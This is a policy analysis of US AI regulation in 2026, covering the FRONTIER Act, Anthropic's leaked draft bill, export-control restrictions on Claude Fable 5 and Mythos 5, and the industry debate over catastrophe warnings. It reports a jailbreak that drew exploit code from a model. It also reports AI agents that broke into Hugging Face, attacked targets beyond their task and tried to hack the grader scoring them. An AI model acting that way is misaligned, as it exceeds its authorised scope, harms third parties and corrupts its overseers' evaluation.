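Administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI's national security risks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a marked change in what they said and did after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

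For the first time, the leading proposal for preemption put real duties on frontier developers. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, but not their use. The audit and transparency duties and the freeze on state laws would then both have expired unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

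Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. But the draft's freeze on state laws went well beyond catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden a California law requiring developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks.

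Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The union federation AFL-CIO opposed it, as did 203 state lawmakers from 42 states. The lawmakers warned in a letter that companies would use the freeze to challenge many kinds of state measures in court. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House had helped defeat, signed the letter and later told a panel, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thought its preemption would make it harmful on balance.

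Lieu's reaction is the most informative. In December he said he could accept preemption in return for a reasonable standard. In June he and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said that a draft with outside audits "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). He never said exactly what standard he had in mind, so he may not have been asking for more than before, but he was certainly not asking for less.

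### What the FRONTIER Act would override

Obernolte and Trahan came back on 23 July with a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, which drops the draft's chapters on jobs and research and deals only with the most advanced models. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts heavier duties on the bigger spenders:

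| | Large developers | Very large developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue over three years | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
| AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Safety plan | Published, and meeting federal minimum standards | The same |
| Outside checks | A yearly audit of whether the company follows its plan | The audit, plus continuing assessment by a federally licensed organisation |
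| Fine for most violations | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day |

The licensed organisation would have to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a much harder test than SB 53's. A 30-day violation could cost $30 million, thirty times SB 53's limit. The low revenue threshold would also cover well-funded laboratories that sell very little.

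The bill's strongest provision would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last 45 days, and the developer generally could not challenge it in court until a final order replaced it. Final orders would last 90 days and could be renewed. Deliberate violations could bring up to ten years in prison. Neither California's law nor New York's gives any official such a power to suspend models.

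Developers would get more than preemption in return. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them. The emergency procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. That protection had become more valuable in June, when the administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks.

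The preemption in Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all tied to catastrophic risk: telling the public or the state about risks and tests, third-party audits, and incident reports. Under Section 9(c), states could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and decide how their own agencies buy and use AI.

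Illinois's audit law would not survive. Its annual audits fall within the second area, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists it, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets of the clause. Colorado's new law on automated decisions would survive, because it concerns hiring and lending rather than catastrophes and mostly regulates the companies that use AI. California's rule on training-data summaries, which the June draft would have overridden, would probably survive too. Only part of Fiefia's Utah bill would survive. The state couldn't require a safety plan or incident reports, but could still require a plan to protect children from chatbots.

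Section 9 defines an "AI developer" as anyone who trains or owns a model, however small, but the federal duties begin at 10²⁶ operations. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, California could not extend its reporting rules to the company that made it, although the state's legislature said in SB 53 that it might need to do this. Read literally, Section 9(b) would still let states ban the release of unreasonably risky models, as SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban is not disclosure, auditing or reporting. It would therefore remove the mild duties that companies already comply with and leave states free to impose the one that companies fought hardest, although a court might still find that such a ban conflicted with the federal law.

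The bill would also preempt state laws at once, while giving large developers up to a year to publish their federal safety plans. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called it the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases. Unlike the June draft's freeze, Section 9 has no expiry date.

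Overall, the industry would have done worse under the July bill than under the June draft. It would have gained permanent preemption instead of a temporary freeze, but over a much smaller area. It would also have faced federal minimum standards and a shutdown power that the secretary could use without first going to court. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no movement after that.

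### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft provides for safety plans, public reports on new models, incident reports and independent evaluators, and it preempts state law in the same three areas. The two differ mainly in who can stop a model and how.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator, and would have to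 weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and noted that it did not require the judge to weigh the harm of *not* blocking the model.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) also criticises the draft because evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The article's other criticism is that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. With the state laws gone, only another act of Congress could make the rules stricter. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act would not.

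Those last two provisions are the most serious problem, because they would fix the rules in place while the models keep changing. Some of the other complaints apply to both bills, since the FRONTIER Act uses the same $1 billion and 50-person thresholds and also prevents other federal agencies from stepping in. Anthropic's draft is also better in places, and Hashim credits its provisions on companies' security and on models that break containment.

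Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court procedure as a guard against abuse but accepted that the bar for using the power couldn't be so high that the government never used it. He promised to rewrite the preemption language, which he called "not precise enough", so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a blog post by thezvi that reprints Cimino's statement, replies that AI emergencies call for taking the model down first and arguing afterwards. Bullock was more forgiving. He thought a safety-minded person might reasonably want weaker emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly, and Anthropic had recent reason for distrust.

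Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weak because they compared it with the FRONTIER Act and with the mood after a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. It is strong compared with the White House's March framework, in which the administration asked for no duties on frontier developers. Seven months later, a bill with mandatory testing, outside evaluation and a way to block a model looked generous to the industry. Anthropic has long been friendlier to regulation than its rivals, though, so its draft is better evidence of how far expectations had moved than of what other companies would accept.

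### After the election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act that made its federal standards a minimum instead of a maximum, so that stricter state laws would stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

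It may be hard to tell which state laws are stricter. A state might require reports within 24 hours but define an incident so narrowly that companies rarely had to file one. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it isn't clear who would decide. More importantly, a floor removes the industry's reason for wanting a federal law. Companies would have to meet the federal duties as well as Illinois's audit rules and any stricter ones that came later. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, told the December panel that what matters to the industry is "a harmonized national approach", which a floor wouldn't guarantee.

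Other Democratic proposals go further. An article in the National Law Review describes six principles from Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. They include enforceable safety standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, independent audits before a model's release and mandatory incident reports. Trahan has also drafted a liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would not override state law. It would let people sue a developer in federal court when its AI does something harmful that would be illegal if a person did it. For example, if an AI agent drained someone's bank account, the victim could sue the company that built the agent without proving that anyone there intended or knew about the theft.

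### How much of this was the price of waiting?

| | What states would lose | What frontier developers would owe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium, July 2025 | Enforcement of AI laws for ten years | Nothing |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that impose "undue burdens" | Nothing specific to frontier models |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Safety plans, reports and six-monthly audits, for three years |
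| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Three kinds of rule on catastrophic risk, permanently | Plans that meet federal standards, audits and obedience to emergency orders |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | The same, with more reporting and disclosure |

Mythos and the spread of state laws explain this shift better than the election does. Mythos made the danger easier to believe in, and the state laws gave Congress texts to copy. Some Republicans may have expected to lose in November and wanted a deal beforehand, but the election can't have caused most of the shift, because they held the White House and both chambers while the terms moved from no duties to audits and shutdown orders. Waiting hurt the industry here in the way Leicht describes, because the terms of a federal law were still unsettled when the news turned bad.

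The change from a ceiling to a floor looks different. Trahan made it 16 days after the vote, once her party no longer needed a Republican co-author to get a bill through the House. The summer's incidents had already weakened the case for overriding state laws, and in October Anthropic was promising to narrow its own preemption language. The FRONTIER Act's ceiling might therefore have shrunk even under a Republican majority, but it's hard to believe it would have disappeared.

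However, an industry that holds out for better terms risks an election that weakens its position. This election result was not a great surprise, since the president's party usually loses House seats at midterms. Had Congress passed a mild federal law with a ceiling in 2025, the new majority would now need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to repeal it. The veto that currently protects developers from strict federal rules would also have protected a national standard. Part of the industry's loss from the election was therefore a result of waiting.

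All this assumes that the industry could have gotten a mild law in 2025. Republicans had 53 senators, so an ordinary bill needed at least seven Democrats, and Lieu's willingness to talk is weak evidence that seven would have voted for one. Unions and many state legislators opposed preemption on almost any terms. By waiting, the industry may have given up a favorable deal, or only a longer negotiation.

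The industry also hasn't lost as much as the table suggests, because none of these proposals has become law. Developers have had no binding federal safety duties in the meantime, and Trump is least likely to sign the November version, which is the worst for them. So far, their actual losses are that they didn't get the ceiling they wanted and that state laws have accumulated without it.

### What could pass before 2029

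Lau and colleagues count 56 members on the Democratic side of the new Senate, four short of the number needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take votes from at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, sees an opening for moderates in this. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must get past a president who prefers light regulation, so members who want to pass a law will have to settle for a light one that deals with the main concerns.

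That follows only if Democrats would rather have a light law than none. Without a federal law, the stricter state laws stay in force, and Democrats will control more state governments in January than they do now. Most Democrats would need a strong reason to give up those laws. A continued stalemate seems more likely than the light-touch law Cato hopes for.

Congress could instead pass a strict law that Trump can't easily refuse. The National Law Review article points out that AI provisions could be attached to spending bills or the annual defence bill, and that a major AI incident could make comprehensive legislation possible. A poor election result might also lead Republicans to reconsider their resistance, and the administration has already restricted some models. Attaching a provision to an important bill makes it harder to veto, but getting it into the bill can be difficult. Supporters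 of the moratorium tried both a budget bill and a defence bill in 2025 and failed with both.

Smaller changes are more plausible. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) suggests that Congress could refuse to fund lawsuits against state AI laws, or give the government's AI testing centre more staff. Committees can also demand documents without passing a law. House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

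The industry also has one chance left before the new members arrive. The outgoing Congress returned on 9 November, and government funding runs out on 11 December. Jones Walker warns that preemption language tends to reappear in must-pass bills. Some safety advocates feared that Anthropic's draft would become the basis for such a last-minute deal.

If that doesn't happen, safety advocates will face a choice like the one the industry faced in 2025. They could probably get support from Obernolte, and perhaps from a few Republican senators, for something close to the July bill, including its ceiling. Or they could hold out for a floor and hope for a friendlier president in 2029. The state laws make waiting easier for them than it was for the industry. But no state law yet lets an official order a dangerous model switched off in an emergency, so advocates who expect such a model within two years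 should be the least willing to wait.

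## Why did a White House opposed to regulation restrict new AI models in 2026?

Until spring 2026, President Trump had mostly been removing rules on AI. On 12 June, the federal government in effect forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for everyone. The Commerce Department did this with export controls, which normally keep weapons and advanced chips from foreign rivals, rather than with an AI law. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back its new model at the White House's request.

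### A hands-off first year

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked a Biden order that had required AI companies to share safety test results with the government (Aletihad, 2026). In April 2025 his budget office dropped some of Biden's safety requirements for federal agencies' own use of AI (Fortune, 2025). That December he targeted state AI laws with Executive Order 14365. Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, said Trump had "saved the AI industry" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025).

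Officials still examined models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department that kept working with developers. In early May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). But CAISI had no power to block a model's release, and nobody had settled which test results should lead officials to try to block one.

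### The quarrel with the Pentagon

In late February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic allow the military "any lawful use" of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk". No American company had received that label before, according to Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026), and the government usually reserves it for Chinese telecoms firms such as Huawei. Trump told the rest of the government to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic went to court, with mixed results.

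The dispute was about what a customer may do with a model, not whether the public should have access to one. But Anthropic was already out of favour with the White House in April, when it announced Claude Mythos, the most alarming model at the time.

Mythos's hacking ability "spooked the national security apparatus", according to a comment quoted in The Week's *AI*. David Sacks, the strongest opponent of regulation in the White House, had lost his post as AI czar in March. Raw Story, summarising a Politico report, describes rival camps in the West Wing, including one with Sacks that still wanted a hands-off policy and another led by Hegseth that wanted "greater barriers" to models like Mythos.

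### An order that asked for volunteers

Officials drafted an executive order inviting developers to show the government their models up to 90 days before release. Companies wanted 14 days. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May in front of AI executives. Sacks, who still had influence, had reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it, but then told Trump that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice, according to Fortune (2026), citing Politico. Trump cancelled the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, pointed out that a few last-minute calls were enough to stop the signing, even though the draft had disclaimed any mandatory authority.

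On 2 June, Trump signed a version of the order with a 30-day limit. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it "gets the balance right", and Politico called it the industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, titled its commentary *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*.

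The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers by that date. A company that joined could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The company and officials would choose those partners together.

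Section 3(c) of the order gives the industry a limited reassurance that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or pre-clearance for new models. The clause restricts only the powers that section 3 creates. Section 5 preserves any authority that agencies already have by law, including export control.

### Claude Fable 5 goes offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners so they could find and fix security flaws.

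On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models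 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, which would make a false claim easy to expose.

Officials still had some reason for caution. A complete bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would have given anyone the hacking ability that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and three days after launch it was hard to be sure that this bypass was minor. But Anthropic says the government had helped test those safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

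Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export them, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The government had required a licence for the two models for 18 days, less than a month after Trump had assured the industry that his order did not authorise such a requirement. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

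### OpenAI's limited release

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, asked the company to release it only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before releasing it. The Decoder reported that Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI agreed but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

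After further testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, saying "no such permission is required or granted", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official was probably right about the law. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its main product on a Friday afternoon, so it couldn't treat a White House request as optional.

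| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the government did | Required an export licence | Required an export licence | Asked for a limited release |
| When | Three days after launch | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Who could use the model | Nobody | Nobody, then some US organisations from 26 June | About 20 companies |
| Restriction began | 12 June | 12 June | 26 June |
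| Restriction ended | Controls lifted 30 June, access restored 1 July | Controls lifted 30 June | Public release 9 July |

### The industry asks for rules

By late June, companies that had spent May trying to shorten a voluntary review were asking for a formal one. An unnamed executive told Politico that the administration had created a "de facto European-style licensing regime", according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). The comparison overstates the European rules. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general models must test them and report serious incidents, but they don't need a licence to release one.

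Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group whose members include some leading AI companies, said there was a "real need for a formal process", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). He wanted to avoid one-off licences for individual products. Some companies feared that if they pressed the White House for answers, they might face export controls too.

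Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the restrictions did far more damage to AI than anything Biden had attempted, including export controls on chips and on the files that make up a trained model. Khan said officials had dismissed the risks, so they hadn't prepared or hired experts, and now ran an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Khan isn't a neutral judge of Biden's record, but executives at frontier companies told Politico much the same. Khan also called the restrictions an "almost complete moratorium on new releases", which looks exaggerated in hindsight, since both companies' models were on general release within two weeks.

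The White House finished its voluntary framework for reviewing new models by the deadline and went through it with the leading companies on 4 August, but decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the contents. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers would submit models when they were nearly ready to launch, and their own staff would have limited access during the review. Models that anyone can download appear to be exempt, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

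Lori Trahan, co-author of the FRONTIER Act, said such oversight belonged in a civilian agency where people could question it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the "behind-closed-doors" process would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's. Because Thierer dislikes most AI regulation, his agreement with Khan is stronger evidence than either man's view alone.

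### Danger, improvisation or a grudge?

Khan argues that officials improvised because years of neglect had left them with no procedure. This is partly right. The government had testers, some of whom knew Fable 5 well, but it had no agreed standard for how bad a jailbreak has to be before officials withdraw a product. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic concedes that the industry has no such standard either, and proposes scoring jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use and how hard they are to discover. With such a scale, the government might have classed the Amazon technique as minor and given Anthropic a week to fix it.

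Another explanation is that models this good at hacking would have forced any administration to act. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called a stricter approach inevitable. The treatment of OpenAI supports this explanation, as does the June order, whose classified test measures only hacking ability. The danger of Mythos-class models explains why officials wanted some control over them, but not why they used a Friday letter that gave no details, especially if the technique in question revealed nothing that weaker models couldn't do.

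Thierer suspected that the administration was acting on a grudge. Three days after the export controls, he said its priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic", according to the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). A grudge became less convincing as a full explanation when OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 later that month, since OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon and its president was helping to pay for the campaign against AI rules. The warning about Fable 5 also came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Still, the administration made only a request of OpenAI, which kept a preview with about 20 customers, but issued a legal order to Anthropic, which lost every customer for both models. Anthropic did not mention any earlier request to withdraw them.

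The government probably acted because of the hacking ability, and it acted so clumsily because it had no set procedure. The evidence for a grudge is circumstantial, but without published rules nobody can rule one out. In a comment reprinted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Ball argued that because the requirements were secret and kept changing, they were in practice stricter for organisations the administration disliked. Ball had joined OpenAI that month, according to The Free Press.

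### Did opposing regulation bring this on?

The episode resembles what Leicht predicted, though it came two years earlier. The industry's allies removed federal oversight, a frightening model appeared, and officials improvised restrictions harsher than the rules they had scrapped. Whether this supports the argument that opposing regulation backfires depends on what regulation the industry could have accepted earlier and whether accepting it would have helped.

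Keeping Biden's order would not have done much, because it gave the government test results but no process for stopping a release. Officials would have had another 17 months of practice at reading those results, which might have made them calmer about the Amazon report. The companies' donors share some responsibility for the order's revocation, because they backed Trump after warning that Biden's safety policies would crush innovation. But Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders the same day and would probably have revoked this one anyway.

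The lobbying in May made even less difference. If Trump had signed the draft on 21 May, the agencies' 60 days would have run until 20 July, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both released their models and regained permission to sell them. A transparency law would not have helped either. California's SB 53 was already in force, and it does not affect when a federal official may use export controls.

A federal law might have protected Anthropic if it had set out when the government may block a model, what evidence it needs and how the company can appeal, and had barred the government from blocking models any other way. No leading proposal in Congress came close until the FRONTIER Act in July, which included a single emergency procedure. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also concludes that only legislation can bind both this administration and the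 next.

The episode is therefore better evidence of the harm done by having no procedure than of the harm done by refusing a moderate law. It also fits Leicht's argument poorly because the harm fell on Anthropic, while the investors who did most to fight regulation lost little. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and in its statement on 12 June it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

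The restrictions were also brief, with less than four weeks between the letter to Anthropic and the public release of GPT-5.6. An accelerationist could reasonably accept them in exchange for almost a year and a half without binding federal duties. The lasting damage may be abroad. Prospect argues that the ban gave an argument to every adviser urging a foreign government to build its own AI, and that much of this AI would probably run on Chinese code, which anyone can download. That would be a bad result for people who oppose regulation because they want to beat China.

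### The September accord

On 29 September Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology executives for lunch at the White House. By then, several AI companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and some of the guests had called for a slowdown, which Trump rejected. He and six of the executives signed the short White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The six were Amodei, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

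They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems
- an internal team that checks that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
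- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

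Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described the commitments as voluntary. Johnson's description is accurate. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standard they apply. A company could therefore comply by hiring a friendly firm to audit a narrow question.

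Endorsing outside auditors was still a real change for the administration. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted the groups best placed to do the work because of their ties to effective altruism, and that Sacks, who was at the lunch, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". It was a smaller change for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already committed to independent evaluators. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which would have made audits compulsory, and the audits they have now promised carry no deadline or fine.

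Trump told reporters that the accord was "a form of protection", but it doesn't protect the companies from the government, because he promised them nothing about how officials would treat their models. Commerce can still impose export controls by letter, as it did in June, and a developer that receives such a letter has no more right to advance notice or to see the evidence than Anthropic had.

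## Do warnings of catastrophe harm the AI industry?

Two weeks before he signed the September accord, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He was responding to Dario Amodei, who had just published an essay on the dangers and later signed the accord too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, another signatory, thought people like Amodei did harm simply by voicing such warnings in public.

### From warnings to harm

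According to the alarm argument, prominent people's warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe frighten the public and turn it against the companies that build AI. Politicians then pass harsh laws, towns refuse data centres, and eventually someone turns violent. Each step needs its own evidence, because a warning can scare people without turning them against anyone, and people can dislike an industry for reasons unrelated to extinction.

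Huang is the best-known advocate of this view. In a September 2026 interview with CBS, he put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero and called it "irresponsible" to scare people (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). A few days later he told the podcaster Ezra Klein that such predictions "are hurtful". He worried that young people might skip college because they expect AI to leave them jobless (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He had said in July that the United States could hurt itself by becoming too fearful (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*).

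David Sacks said in mid-September that concern about AI was "becoming a panic", and that political actors had an incentive to amplify it before an election. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he told companies to make their products safe or step aside, and to stop "making the public afraid that they're doing a bad job". Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, spoke of a "doomsday cult". Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026), the conservative commentary that carried his remarks, warned that an imagined apocalypse was becoming the starting point for public policy.

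OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in April that negative opinions of AI "do have consequences", as quoted in TechRadar's *'This is not fun and games…'*. He blamed "doomers", but also AI companies, for predicting extreme things that hadn't happened.

Huang and Sacks object to the odds and dates that people attach to AI's dangers, but they don't claim that AI is harmless. Huang calls safety "paramount". Sacks said in May 2025 that losing control of AI and widespread job losses were legitimate worries, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that collects his attacks on Anthropic. Both men have money at stake, since Huang's company, Nvidia, sells AI chips and Sacks invests in technology companies.

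### The dispute of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had told them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Financial Express. Anthropic later disclosed similar but less severe incidents of its own.

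On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a thread on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were gambling with people's lives. The thread drew tens of millions of views in under a day, according to MercoPress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI “could kill us all”* (2026). Hours later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. In a follow-up he said that present models pose little risk and that his concern was a superintelligence arising from AI systems improving themselves.

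Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's thread. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because the Hugging Face agents had behaved in a way that could be catastrophic in a more capable system. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

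He now proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to bring in authoritarian countries. Companies would keep training models throughout. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in the evaluators.

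Sam Altman agreed within hours and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward" and linked it to his own plan for an industry body that would test frontier models before release. Amazon was less enthusiastic and said it didn't see a choice between progress and safety.

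Trump rejected the idea at once, saying it would help China. According to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026), he called it a "sick conspiracy" on 14 September and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart, "High IQ" president. China's official press was hostile for the opposite reason. The state newspaper Global Times described the essay as an attempt to curb Chinese AI (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Huang's interview with CBS came about a week after the essay.

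### Are the warnings self-serving?

Huang told CBS that people who build AI and also predict the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he said he didn't know what their motives were.

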